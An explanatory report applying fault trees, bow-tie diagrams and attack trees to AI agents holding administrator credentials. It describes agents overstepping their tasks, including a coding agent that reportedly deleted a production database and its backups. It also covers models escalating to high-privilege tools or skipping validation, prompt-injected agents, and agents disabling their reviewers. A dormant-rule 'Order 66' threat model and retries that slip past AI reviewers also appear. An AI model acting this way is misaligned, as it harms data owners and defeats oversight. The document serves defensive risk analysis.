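# Hazard analysis for AI agents with privileged access, and correlated failure in their components

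## AI agents with privileged access and the terms of hazard analysis

Hazard analysis is the systematic study of how a system could cause serious loss and of the safeguards against it. Engineers developed its methods for missiles, chemical plants and nuclear reactors, and some are now applying them to artificial intelligence. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026), for example, adapts several classic techniques to AI systems, including those that take actions on computers as well as answer questions. The need for this analysis grows with the access that companies give such systems, because a program that drafts emails can embarrass its owner, but one that holds an administrator's password can delete the owner's records.

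*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) describes an AI agent as a large language model that has tools, credentials and an objective, and chooses its own actions to pursue that objective. The tools distinguish it from a chatbot. The model itself produces only text, and other software turns some of that text into commands. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) calls this step a tool invocation, meaning any request from the model that makes an outside system read, write, compute, send or change something. A tool invocation can turn a mistake in the model's text into damage to an outside system, such as a deleted database.

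Privileged access means permissions that let an agent change production systems (the live systems that customers depend on), other accounts, security settings or its own restrictions.

### The parts of a deployed agent

*Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) models an agent as a language model, a set of tools, the environment in which the tools run, and the authority available to the agent. Hazard analysis needs a finer division, because each component can fail in its own way and several components exist only to catch the failures of others.

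The model picks the next action. The surrounding software assembles the model's input, interprets its output, runs the commands, stores memory between steps and retries after errors. Tools are the functions the agent can call, such as a database query, a command line or a cloud provider's interface. Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that outside systems accept as proof of authority. An agent often has more credentials than anyone intended. If a cloud key sits in the environment where the agent runs, every command the agent starts can use that key, whatever the task. Goel calls this ambient authority.

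A hazard analysis that covers only the model would miss many faults, because the software around the model also fails. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026) examined 385 faults from 40 open-source agent projects and sorted them into 34 types. The most common root causes were mismatched data formats (28.0%) and changes in outside software that a project relied on (21.9%). These figures probably understate the model's part in failures, since developers file and close reports about bugs they can fix, and a single bad judgement by a model seldom leads to a report.

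The remaining parts are meant to stop or repair harm. An AI reviewer is a model that inspects another agent's proposed actions and can block them. A human approver does the same job more slowly but with more authority. Goel lists the drawbacks of human approval: delay, fatigue after many routine approvals, and no protection against errors in operations that the person has already approved. A sandbox confines the agent to an isolated environment with few permissions and little network access, but the agent can still affect systems outside it in ways that are easy to miss. Goel describes a sandboxed agent that triggers an automated build-and-deploy pipeline, which then runs outside the sandbox with production credentials. Logs don't prevent harm by themselves, but people need them to notice a failure and reconstruct it. The recovery system (backups, rollback, and the staff who know how to use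 them) matters only after everything else has failed to prevent the harm.

### Least privilege

The standard remedy for excess authority is the principle of least privilege, which gives each user or program only the permissions its job requires. Practice falls far short of this. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites one vendor's study in which accounts used 1% of their permissions, and another study in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub, the code-hosting site, had more privilege than they needed. The excess persists because most of it goes unused, so nobody notices the danger. The paper also gives an example in which someone asks an agent to summarise the open issues in one code repository. The task takes two read-only tools, but the agent's token also gives it access to every other tool in every other repository.

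Surapani and colleagues distinguish five levels at which an agent can be limited to what its job requires: tool inventory, invocation, argument, data and delegation. For an agent that maintains databases, the owner decides at the inventory level whether it has a delete tool at all, at the invocation level whether it may call that tool during the present task, and at the argument level which tables the call may name. The data level covers which records the agent may read or pass on, and the delegation level covers how much of its authority it may hand to a helper agent. A single administrator credential gives the agent unrestricted access at all five levels.

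*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that an agent's permissions should shrink and grow with the task, and that any increase should need explicit authorisation rather than come from broad rights set at deployment. Under its division of work, developers build checks that run before each tool call, deployers decide which actions need fresh approval, and cloud platforms supply the isolated environments.

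Permissions limit which tools an agent can use, but within those limits it may choose a powerful tool when a less powerful one would do. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in 544 simulated tasks. Each task offered three low-privilege and three high-privilege tools, and the researchers checked that any of the six could complete it alone. They also made the low-privilege tools fail at times for temporary reasons, such as a connection error. Six of the eleven models tested used a high-privilege tool in more than 30% of tasks within five turns. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, did so in 64.9% of tasks, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 each did so in less than 10%.

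Temporary failures accounted for much of the difference. GPT-5.2 went straight to a high-privilege tool in only 5 tasks, but it escalated in 13 after trying one low-privilege tool and in 35 after trying two. The scoring is strict because it counts escalation as a fault whenever a third low-privilege tool remains untried, and some human engineers would have escalated at that point too. But temporary failures are normal in operations work, and infrastructure tasks produced some of the study's highest rates of high-privilege tool use for several models.

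Goel's experiment is much smaller but supports the same conclusion. He gave an agent built on GPT-5.1 five tools and ran four scenarios ten times each without protection. The agent overstepped its task in four of ten runs where it had a command line it did not need, in nine of ten where a file contained hostile instructions (an attack known as prompt injection), and in all ten runs of each of the two scenarios where commands or pipeline scripts could access secrets. These results show that it takes little for the agent to overstep, but ten runs of a scenario designed to expose a weakness cannot give a rate for real deployments.

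Yang and colleagues found that prompt instructions gave only limited help once tools began to fail, while further training on privilege choices helped substantially. Both methods only change what the model tends to do, so neither is a good last line of defence. Most research therefore enforces least privilege outside the model, as *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) notes. Examples include rules that check each tool call and software that hides unneeded tools at each step.

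### What privilege changes for the analyst

Unlike a pump in a chemical plant, an agent with administrator rights may be able to tamper with its own safeguards. It might switch off the reviewer, shorten how long backups are kept, or grant itself a new role. It need not be malicious to do so, since an agent told to make a deployment succeed may treat a failing safety check as one more obstacle. One of the risk types in the study by Yang and colleagues covers this case, where the high-privilege tool skips a validation step. Qwen3.5-397B chose such tools in 45.7% of the relevant tasks, and Claude 4.6 Sonnet in 0.9%. To prevent this kind of tampering, Pan and colleagues want every tool call, credential request and outgoing message to pass through an independent checkpoint that the agent can neither disable nor alter. They advise restricting an agent's authority as one would restrict that of an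 untrusted service account. The analyst therefore also has to record, for each safeguard, whether the agent's own credential gives access to it.

The next concerns are speed and irreversibility. In April 2026 a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. According to the founder, Jer Crane, in ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took*, one call to the company's cloud provider removed the database and all its volume-level backups in nine seconds. The agent had been working in a test environment when it hit a credential problem and tried to fix it. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* reports that it used a token that the company intended for a limited function but that carried broad permissions. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes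 PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) puts the outage at 30 hours. Nearly all of this rests on Crane's account. If it is right, the important detail is that one permission covered both the database and its backups, which nominally would have had to fail separately.

Permissions that are harmless individually can also be harmful in combination, and a line-by-line review misses this. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) gives two forms of the problem. An agent may have no access to sensitive data but be authorized to approve someone else's access. Or an agent may write to a file that a second, more powerful agent reads and acts on, which effectively extends the first agent's reach to include the second agent's permissions.

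Parisel proposes a way to screen for such cases. He arranges a company's resources in a tree of organisational units. If the smallest unit that contains two resources lies at depth *D*, the distance between them is 2^−(2*D*+1). This is one half if they share no unit below the company as a whole, one eighth if they share a unit one level down, and a quarter of the previous value at each further level. Sensitive resources multiply the distance by up to two. One agent counts as able to influence another if it meets two conditions. It must be able to write what the other reads or exchange messages with it, and the two agents' permissions must span at least a threshold distance chosen by the company. The result is a map of links to investigate. Parisel notes that a link does not prove that one agent can command another, and the map depends heavily on the threshold. Surapani and colleagues list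 limits on combined permissions among the main unsolved problems.

### Loss, hazard, top event and barrier

A loss is damage to something the people concerned want to keep, such as a company's only record of its customers' bookings. A hazard is a system state that can lead to a loss under unfavourable conditions. For example, if an agent has delete rights on a production database during a task that does not need them, that state is a hazard even if nothing goes wrong.

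The top event is the single unwanted event from which an analyst builds a fault tree or a bow-tie diagram. It has to be precise. "The agent misbehaves" is too vague, because two people could watch the same run and disagree about whether it happened. "Production data lost beyond recovery" is much better. The NASA manual *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) illustrates this with aircraft: people may argue for years over whether a design is a success, but few will dispute that a crash is a failure.

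A barrier is a safeguard that prevents the top event or limits its consequences. Many engineers call it a "control", but that word has another meaning in control-structure analysis, a method for hazards that arise even when every component works. Analysts measure a barrier's quality by its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it does not work when it is needed. If one command in a thousand is destructive, a reviewer that approves everything is right 99.9% of the time, but its probability of failure on demand is 1. Overall accuracy is therefore almost useless for judging a reviewer. The useful figure is the share of destructive commands that it approves, and for a backup it is the share of necessary restorations that fail.

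### Starting from the event, the component or the deviation

Fault tree analysis works from the top down. The analyst states the top event, asks what could directly cause it, asks the same of each cause, and stops at basic events, which the tree does not break down further. The finished tree yields the minimal cut sets, the smallest sets of basic events that together produce the top event. Stamatelatos and colleagues warn that a tree covers only one top event and the faults that the analyst thought realistic.

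Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works in the opposite direction. The analyst lists the ways each component could fail and traces the effect of each failure on the whole system. The NASA handbook gives the example of two amplifiers in parallel, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. Ninety per cent of failures leave an amplifier dead but do no harm, because the other still works. Five per cent are short circuits that disable the whole system, and the handbook cautiously treats the remaining five per cent as equally serious. Adding the serious cases for both amplifiers gives a 2 in 10,000 chance that a single failure disables the system. This figure excludes the case in which both amplifiers go dead at once, because FMEA considers faults one at a time.

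Pan and colleagues' FMEA for AI systems lists ambiguous procedures, excess permissions, a mistaken target and missing rollback as typical causes of unsafe actions, and an attempted destructive call as one of the warning signs. Such a table is a good way to avoid overlooking individual failures. For an agent with two reviewers and a backup, though, it can be falsely reassuring, because the system can survive each failure on its own and so no row looks alarming. The danger is that several components fail together, above all through a common-cause failure, in which one shared cause defeats them.

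A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) starts from deviations. A team states what each part of a design should do, then applies guide words such as "no", "more", "reverse" or "late" to that intention. For an agent, the guide words might produce "no approval before the command", "more rows deleted than requested" or "backup taken late". The method is thorough but slow. In *ICI's Chemical Engineers and their Colleagues*, a history published by the Institution of Chemical Engineers, a superintendent recalls that an early study at an Australian plant took nine months at two days a week. That pace suits a plant that will stay unchanged for years better than it suits an agent, because a new model, prompt or tool can invalidate the findings. Pan and colleagues want the affected parts retested after every such change.

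Fault trees come from the American nuclear missile programme. The 1963 revision of Boeing's *WS-133B Fault Tree Analysis Program Plan* credits the concept to a Bell Telephone Laboratories report of 15 September 1962 on launch safety for the Minuteman missile. The plan's ground rules include assuming that failures occur at random. In 1981 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the standard manual, the *Fault Tree Handbook* by Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues. The origin of the bow-tie diagram, which places the top event in the middle with its causes on one side and its consequences on the other, is less certain. The UK government's page *BowTie* traces it to notes for a 1979 lecture at the University of Queensland and calls the exact origin unclear. IChemE gives a more detailed account, in which David Gill of the British chemical company ICI presented the technique on an internal course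 in 1975, his paper was in the 1979 course notes, and Queensland staff received those notes only in 2007. That account relies on the memories of former colleagues, but it names them, and it would explain how the university became associated with the diagram. The oil company Shell adopted the method after the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster of 1988, and its use spread from there.

### The running example

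The calculations use one invented example. A company runs an operations agent that performs routine maintenance and holds an administrator credential for the production database. Some of its commands are destructive, meaning they would delete or corrupt production data that the company wants to keep. Two AI reviewers inspect every command before it runs, and either can block it. No person approves individual commands, because nobody could carefully read a million of them a year. If a destructive command runs, the company tries to restore the data from backup. The top event is the unrecoverable loss of production data.

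| Input | Illustrative value |
|---|---|
| Tasks per year | 1,000,000 |
| Tasks in which the agent issues a destructive command | 1 in 1,000 |
| Destructive commands that the first AI reviewer misses | 1 in 10 |
| Destructive commands that the second AI reviewer misses | 1 in 10 |
| Recoveries from backup that fail | 1 in 100 |

The values are illustrative round numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy, and are not based on measurements of any real agent. The last three are probabilities of failure on demand. They do not show whether the two reviewers tend to miss the same commands, or whether the administrator credential also gives access to the backups.

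## Fault trees for an agent with privileged access

Stamatelatos and colleagues prescribe eight steps for a fault-tree analysis, five of which come before the tree is constructed: stating the objective, defining the top event, and setting the scope, the resolution and the ground rules. The scope specifies which failures count, which version of the design and which period the tree describes, and the system's initial state. The resolution is the level of detail at which the analyst stops looking for causes.

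For the operations agent, the objective is to estimate how often the company will permanently lose data and to identify which barriers prevent that loss. The scope is a single task that one version of the agent carries out under one prompt, starting with the database intact and both reviewers running.

The top event is the unrecoverable loss of production data, and a small change in that wording would produce a different tree. If the top event were "production data destroyed", the tree would not include the backups, because they matter only once the data are gone. If it were "customers cannot use the service for a day", a slow restoration would count as a failure even if it recovered every record. The NASA handbook makes the same point about a crewed launch, where loss of the vehicle, loss of the crew and loss of the mission would probably lead to three different trees.

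### Drawing the gates

Gates connect an event to its causes. *Fault Tree Analysis*, Ruijters and Stoelinga's survey of more than 150 papers, describes four common ones. An AND gate produces its output only if all its inputs occur, an OR gate needs at least one, and a voting gate needs at least *k* of its *N* inputs. An INHIBIT gate works like an AND gate with two inputs, a cause and a background condition, and analysts use it to make a diagram easier to read.

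The company loses data beyond recovery only if something destroys the data and the recovery then fails, so an AND gate sits directly under the top event. On the destruction side, another AND gate is needed because the agent has to issue a destructive command and both reviewers, either of which can block it, have to miss it. On the recovery side, an OR gate is used because recovery fails if the restoration goes wrong or if the agent has deleted the backups too. An INHIBIT gate shows that the agent can delete the backups only if its credential allows it.

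| Symbol | Basic event or condition |
|---|---|
| D | The agent issues a destructive command |
| R1 | The first AI reviewer misses it |
| R2 | The second AI reviewer misses it |
| B | Recovery from the backups fails |
| K | The same command also deletes the backups |
| S | The agent's credential can delete the backups |

The tree could also include reasons a reviewer might miss a command, such as a command too long for the reviewer's input, a misleading comment in the code, or a misunderstanding of the database. The analyst can stop at "the first reviewer misses it" if the company can estimate that event as a whole but not its parts. One good reason to go further is that the same cause might appear in two places. In an example from Ruijters and Stoelinga, a computer has two processors and one power supply. The power supply's failure appears under each processor in the diagram, but it is a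 single event that stops both. Similarly, if the two reviewers receive commands through the same logging service, a fault in that service is a single event that belongs under both.

### Minimal cut sets

With a dot for AND and a plus sign for OR, the tree becomes a Boolean expression:

T = (D · R1 · R2) · (B + K · S)

Multiplying out the brackets gives:

T = D · R1 · R2 · B + D · R1 · R2 · K · S

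Each product is now a minimal cut set. In the first, the agent issues a destructive command, both reviewers miss it and the recovery fails. In the second, the recovery procedure may have no faults, but the command has also deleted the backups.

If the first set also included the loss of the logs, it would still be a cut set but no longer a minimal one, because the other events are already sufficient. Two rules of Boolean algebra remove such redundancy. The first reduces a repeated event to a single one (X · X = X), and the second removes any set that contains a smaller cut set (X + X · Y = X).

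This tree is small enough to reduce by hand. In large trees, the number of minimal cut sets can grow exponentially with the number of basic events, so analysts use software and often look only for the short sets. Ruijters and Stoelinga defend this shortcut by arguing that many components seldom all fail together. Their argument is reasonable for components that fail independently, but much less so for two language models that read the same text. Analysts should therefore check what the members of a long cut set have in common before dismissing it as unlikely.

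### The calculation with independent failures

If the inputs to a gate are independent, the formulas are short. For an AND gate, the probabilities multiply:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

For an OR gate, the analyst calculates the chance that no input occurs and subtracts it from one:

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Suppose that the agent's credential cannot reach the backups. Then S is false, the second cut set disappears, and only D, R1, R2 and B remain. With the illustrative values from the running example, the probability of the top event is

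0.001 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0000001,

or 1 in 10 million per task. At a million tasks a year, the company should expect 0.1 events a year, or one every ten years on average. If the tasks are independent of each other as well, the chance of at least one such loss in a given year is about 9.5%.

The intermediate figures are worth writing down because the company can check them within a year or so, whereas checking the final figure of 0.1 would take several decades. The agent issues 1,000 destructive commands a year. The first reviewer misses 100 of them and the second misses 10 of those 100, so the company has to restore its data from backup about ten times a year. If it had to do so forty times last year, something in the tree is wrong.

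The rule for combining the reviewers matters as much as their number. In the running example each reviewer has a veto, so a destructive command gets through 1% of the time. Suppose the company finds that the reviewers block too much harmless work and decides to stop a command only when both object. One miss then lets a command through, so the AND gate becomes an OR gate and the probability rises to 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%. The expected number of unrecoverable losses rises from 0.1 to 1.9 a year. A majority vote among three such reviewers fails when at least two miss the command, which happens 2.8% of the time, so it stops fewer destructive commands than two reviewers who each have a veto.

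The rare-event approximation adds up the probabilities of the minimal cut sets. For the majority vote, these sets are the three possible pairs of reviewers, each with a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The sum is 0.03, slightly more than the exact 0.028, because each pair's probability includes the case in which all three reviewers fail. Ruijters and Stoelinga get the same two figures for a computer with three memory units. The approximation never gives too low an answer, provided that the probability of each set is right, and it is accurate when failures are rare. It works badly when they are common. For ten independent cut sets with a probability of 0.1 each, the sum is 1, while the true value is 0.65.

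An analysis of this agent is most likely to go wrong in the probabilities of the individual sets. Ruijters and Stoelinga give the extreme case of an AND gate whose two inputs are really the same event, with a probability of 0.1. The gate's probability is then 0.1, but someone who treats the inputs as independent will calculate 0.01. *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk*, by Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues (2026), measures a safeguard by how many times less likely it makes a catastrophe. Here, each reviewer reduces the probability by a factor of 10 and the backups reduce it by a factor of 100, which multiply to 10,000. Karim and colleagues accept this multiplication only as an approximation for safeguards with separate effects, and say that the analyst must model overlapping ones jointly. The figure of 0.1 losses a year uses the full factor of 10,000, so it is the most optimistic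 result that these inputs can reasonably support.

### Which event matters most

An importance measure ranks basic events by their contribution to the top event. A common one is Fussell-Vesely importance, which is calculated from the minimal cut sets, as PTC's *Fussell-Vesely Importance* explains. With the rare-event approximation, an event's importance is the sum of the probabilities of the minimal cut sets that contain it, divided by the sum of the probabilities of all minimal cut sets.

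With the backups out of reach, there is only one minimal cut set, so D, R1, R2 and B all have an importance of 1 and the measure doesn't rank them. Preventing any one of the four would prevent the loss, and halving the probability of any one would halve the risk. The company should start with whichever is cheapest to improve. If three reviewers vote by majority, each reviewer belongs to two of the three failing pairs and has an importance of two thirds. Even if one reviewer were perfect, the loss could still happen if the other two both failed.

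### A permission as a switch

Most entries in the tree have a probability between zero and one, but the credential's permission to delete the backups, S, is either true or false at any moment. Engineers call an entry that they set to true or false a house event. Setting S to false removes every cut set that contains it. When S is true, the command can destroy the backups along with the production data.

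Turning the switch on also lowers the importance of B below 1, because the company can now lose its data without any fault in the recovery procedure. D, R1 and R2 still have an importance of 1, since both cut sets contain them. Spending on restoration drills now improves safety less than before, and nobody would notice this from the drill records alone.

The PocketOS deletion was a worse case because, by the founder's account, one call removed both the database and its backups. If every command that destroys the data also destroys the backups, K follows from D, and the second cut set shrinks to D, R1 and R2. The set with the failed recovery then contains a smaller cut set, so it is no longer minimal. The backups are therefore no longer a barrier against this top event.

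The agent might also delete the backups with a separate command, perhaps during an earlier task to free storage space. The cut set is then longer, because the reviewers have to approve two commands. The reviewers' miss rate of 1 in 10 doesn't apply to the backup deletion, because it covers only commands that harm production data. Reviewers with narrow instructions may have no reason to block the deletion. A tree that covers one task at a time would also leave out the earlier deletion, so the analyst would have to widen the scope.

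Other permissions enter the tree the same way. Suppose the administrator credential can change the review settings. The event "the first reviewer misses the command" then becomes an OR gate, whose output occurs if the reviewer misses the command or the agent has turned the reviewer off. If one setting controls both reviewers, turning them off is a single event that can replace R1 and R2. The new cut set contains a destructive command, disabled reviewers and a failed recovery, which is one fewer failure than before.

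A switch belongs in the tree only if something outside the agent keeps it in position. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) states that removing a capability reliably shrinks what an agent can do only if an independent mechanism checks every action, and that a list of permissions the model itself interprets does not meet that standard. A line in the prompt that forbids the agent to touch the backups may make K less likely, but it leaves S on. If an administrator credential can grant itself new rights, the analyst has to replace S with an OR gate with two inputs: the credential already had the right, or the agent acquired it during the task.

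### What a basic event means for a language model

Engineers can estimate how often a valve fails by watching many similar valves under similar conditions. A language model's failures depend mainly on what it has to read and do, rather than on wear, so the probability of a basic event describes the model and its workload together.

Suppose that all the agent's destructive commands occur in database migrations, that migrations make up 1% of its tasks, and that one migration in ten goes wrong. The probability of D is then 1 in 1,000, as in the running example. If the share of migrations doubles in a busy quarter, so does the probability of D, even if the model and prompt stay the same. Unreliable tools may also raise it, since temporary failures made models more likely to use high-privilege tools in the experiment by Yang and colleagues. A company that measured the probability of D in a week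 when everything worked would underestimate it for a week with an unreliable network.

A new model version or a rewritten prompt also changes the component, even if the service keeps its name. The NASA handbook's requirement to tie a fault tree to a design version and a time period therefore matters more for an agent than for most machinery. The company should record the model version, prompt and mix of tasks with each probability, and treat the probability as out of date when any of them changes.

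Retries cause a less obvious error. The calculation assumes one destructive command per task, but the software around an agent often lets it try again after a refusal. If the agent can reword a blocked command and submit it up to five times, and each review is independent, the chance that at least one version gets past both reviewers rises from 1% to 4.9%, even though the reviewers are no less accurate than before.

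A reviewer's miss rate is hard to measure because real destructive commands are rare and missed ones may go unnoticed. Planting destructive commands and counting how many the reviewer approves may underestimate the rate. People who write test cases tend to write recognisable ones, such as a command that deletes a whole table, whereas the agent's real destructive commands may look like competent work. *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a developer asks an agent to cancel all unpaid bookings older than 90 days. The agent writes a valid database command but leaves out the condition "unpaid", so the command also cancels paid bookings. To catch this, a reviewer has to compare the command with the request and notice that the condition is missing.

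A reviewer that misses 1 in 10 planted commands could miss half of the real ones. The test can also overstate the miss rate, since a test team may deliberately write commands that are harder to recognise than the agent's usual mistakes. A better test would use commands the agent produced, sampled in proportion to the kinds of work it does. A miss rate measured on planted commands belongs in the fault tree only with a wide margin of uncertainty.

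Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) object more broadly in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that classical probabilistic risk assessment assumes analysts can broadly identify in advance how a system might fail. Language models work in open-ended settings, their reasoning is opaque, and their outputs can hide their own errors, so they consider the classical method a poor fit without significant adaptation. Defining basic events by their outcome partly answers this objection, because the analyst can count destructive commands without knowing why the agent issued them. But it does not help with a failure route missing from the tree, such as an agent shortening the retention period for backups while tidying up. Some losses also occur even though every component works as designed, and a fault tree represents these poorly.

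### Attack trees

Security analysts use attack trees, which are closely related to fault trees. An attack tree, which the security writer Bruce Schneier described in 1999, puts an attacker's goal at the top and breaks it down into the steps that would achieve it. Van hamme and colleagues base their risk assessment method, MATRA, on attack trees and demonstrate it on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. In their hypothetical deployment, a solo developer runs an online booking service, and the assistant has access to a command line, files, email and the live customer database.

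Each MATRA tree starts from a harmful outcome, such as corrupted booking records. The tree divides that outcome into objectives that must all be met, then lists techniques for each objective and the specific routes that the system offers. Analysts rate each route as low, moderate or high in likelihood. For a route that an attacker might use, they compare the attacker's skill with the skill required, then consider the existing safeguards. An objective takes the rating of its most likely route, and the scenario takes the rating of its least likely objective. The analysts then combine likelihood and impact into a risk score from 1 to 9.

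MATRA replaces the OR formula with a maximum and the AND formula with a minimum. The maximum suits a single attacker who picks the easiest path, but it suits accidents less well because any path can lead to harm. Ten independent paths, each with a 0.1 probability of leading to harm, would get a rating based on 0.1, although the probability that at least one does so is about 0.65. Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that their rule may underestimate risk when several moderate paths interact.

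The minimum, by contrast, is an upper bound, because several events cannot all happen together more often than the rarest of them. In the running example it is 0.001, which is 10,000 times the product, and adding a second reviewer would not lower it. It would be correct if the barriers failed on exactly the occasions when the agent did, but it is far too pessimistic if they fail independently.

For harm without an attacker, MATRA's trees are fault trees with coarse ratings. For example, the mistaken cancellation of paid bookings requires both a wrong command from the model and the ability to carry it out. Van hamme and colleagues rate its likelihood as moderate and its impact as high, for a score of 6. A read-only database role lowers the score to 3 by stopping the agent from changing any record. Running the agent's commands in a sandbox doesn't help, because the agent has to reach the database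 to do its job. In fault tree terms, the read-only role is a switch set to off. The operations agent can't use a read-only role because its maintenance work involves writing to the database, but the company could still withhold the right to delete tables or backups.

The scores deserve some caution because they rest on expert judgement, as Van hamme and colleagues say, and small choices change them. Their impact table rates accidental damage to the database's integrity as moderate, but each scenario takes the highest rating from any source of threat, including attackers. With the rating for accidental damage, the scores would be 4 and 2 instead of 6 and 3. The read-only role looks worthwhile either way, and such scores are best used for comparisons like this one.

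In another scenario, a malicious customer tries to obtain other customers' records through the assistant, and the score is 9, the maximum. The channels through which the data could leave are inputs to an OR gate. Sandboxing blocks one of them, but the score stays at 9 because others remain open. It drops to 3 only after the developer restricts all of them.

In the abstract of a talk planned for November 2026, Vukmirovic (2026), a head of information security, proposes using attack trees and fault trees together. Attack trees would give the routes to a bad outcome, and fault trees would show which routes to close first and how to test that they are closed. The methods overlap somewhat, since MATRA also ranks routes. But attack trees encourage analysts to search for routes that would not occur by accident, while fault trees require them to state how often each event happens and how the events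 combine. An agent with privileged access needs both, because the model could misuse its administrator credential by mistake or because someone has steered it.

### Path sets and the "Order 66" analysis

While minimal cut sets list the ways to fail, a minimal path set is a smallest set of basic events whose absence guarantees that the top event does not happen. With the backups out of reach, the running example has four minimal path sets of one event each: D, R1, R2 and B. For instance, if either reviewer never missed a destructive command, this top event could not happen, whatever else went wrong.

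With S on, the last of these path sets grows to contain both B and K, meaning that recovery works and the command leaves the backups alone. K is needed because the command may have deleted the backups.

Each path set must contain at least one event from every cut set. Otherwise, the top event could still occur even if every event in the path set were prevented. *BFL* (2022), which presents a formal logic for fault trees, gives an example with two minimal cut sets of two events each. The example has four minimal path sets, one for each way of picking one event from each pair. To find path sets in a larger tree, an analyst can swap the AND and OR gates, replace each failure with its absence, and find the minimal cut sets of the new tree.

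Matsuoka's paper of August 2026 uses the term "cut set" for what fault-tree practice calls a path set. The paper analyses a hypothetical event called "Order 66", after the command in the *Star Wars* films that turns a trusted army against those it protected. In this event, many deployed agents carry the same dormant harmful rule, and something later activates it in all of them. Matsuoka found no public record of the complete sequence in evidence up to 5 August 2026, although researchers have demonstrated separate parts of it.

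Six conditions are necessary in every version. A harmful rule is present, it persists, something activates it, the agent has effective authority to act, a valuable target lies within that authority, and containment and recovery fail. The problem must also reach many agents, and the paper gives three ways for that to happen:

- a widely distributed component carries the rule, and the activation reaches many agents;
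- the rule enters through stored data after release, and the activation reaches many agents;
- the problem spreads from agent to agent.

Each of these combines with the six common conditions to form one minimal cut set, so there are three minimal cut sets, with seven or eight members each. Matsuoka lists eight "minimal cut sets", but these are actually the minimal path sets, because removing all the conditions in any one of them prevents the event. Six of them contain one common condition each. The seventh contains wide activation and agent-to-agent spread, and the eighth contains the distributed component, the stored data and agent-to-agent spread.

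| Term in fault-tree practice | Meaning | Running example, backups out of reach | "Order 66" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal cut set | Smallest set of events that together produce the top event | One set: D, R1, R2, B | Three sets of seven or eight conditions |
| Minimal path set | Smallest set of events whose absence prevents the top event | Four sets of one event each | Eight sets, which Matsuoka calls "cut sets" |

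Matsuoka's usage is natural if one thinks of cutting the links in a chain, but confusing it with the fault-tree meaning would reverse the advice. A cut set with one member is a single point of failure and an urgent problem in a fault tree, whereas in the "Order 66" paper it is a single place where a defender could stop the whole event. A reader who took "failed recovery" for an ordinary cut set would conclude that failed recovery causes the catastrophe by itself, when the paper claims that successful recovery prevents it.

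Matsuoka does not calculate a probability and warns against treating the conditions as factors to multiply. Success rates from separate experiments, each with its own model and software, may not hold when the steps occur together. The structure is still useful without numbers because the eight sets differ in how well a company can enforce them. Showing that a model contains no dormant rule requires knowledge of its internals and stored data that perhaps nobody has. Ordinary software outside the model can deny it authority, keep valuable targets out of its reach and protect the backups.

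The paper compares four imagined systems. A model that can only chat may contain the rule and respond to the activation, but it cannot delete anything. An isolated agent with a recoverable workspace can damage only that workspace. A network of agents with shared memory, broad tools, common credentials and no independent recovery leaves all three routes open. A hardened version of the same network blocks each route in at least two places, using signed releases, checks on what agents may write to memory, least privilege and backups that the agents cannot alter.

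## Bow-tie diagrams and layers of protection

A fault tree ends at its top event, but the people who run a plant or a database also need to know what could happen next and what would limit the damage. A bow-tie diagram shows the causes on the left, the top event in the centre and the consequences on the right. Preventive barriers sit on the lines from the causes to the centre, and mitigating barriers sit on the lines from the centre to the consequences.

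*Assessing Cyber Risks in Hydropower Systems Through HAZOP and Bow-Tie Analysis* (Frempong-Kore, Sahay and colleagues, 2026) presents a bow-tie for the spillway gates of a dam. The top event is loss of control over the gates. The causes include false sensor readings, hydraulic failure and a misconfigured controller, and the preventive barriers include redundant sensors, backup power and operator training. The consequences include flooding downstream and water running over the top of the dam, and the mitigating barriers include emergency gate closure, flood warnings and manual override. The paper puts loss of control at the centre because at that point the plant can no longer regulate the water reliably, but the worst harm has not yet happened.

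In April 2025 intruders got past a weak password, opened the gates of the Lake Risevatnet dam in Norway and released about 7.2 million litres of water over four hours. The top event had occurred, but no barrier prevented harm. Nobody was hurt, largely because the river was well below flood level. To draw a bow-tie of the incident, people have to distinguish between barriers that worked and luck.

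### Event trees on the right-hand side

A bow-tie diagram joins a fault tree on the left to an event tree on the right, as *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) explains. An event tree starts from one event and works forward in time. At each safeguard it splits into two branches, one where the safeguard works and one where it fails. The frequency of an outcome is the frequency of the starting event multiplied by the probabilities of all the branches leading to that outcome.

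In the running example, 10 destructive commands a year get past both reviewers, and recovery then fails 1 time in 100. To give the event tree more than one split, suppose recovery has two stages: a quick rollback to a recent snapshot, which fails 1 time in 10, and a slower restoration from an offline copy, which also fails 1 time in 10. The company should then expect 9 short outages, 0.9 long outages and 0.1 unrecoverable losses a year. The fault tree gave only the figure for unrecoverable losses, although the company may well lose more customers to the long outages.

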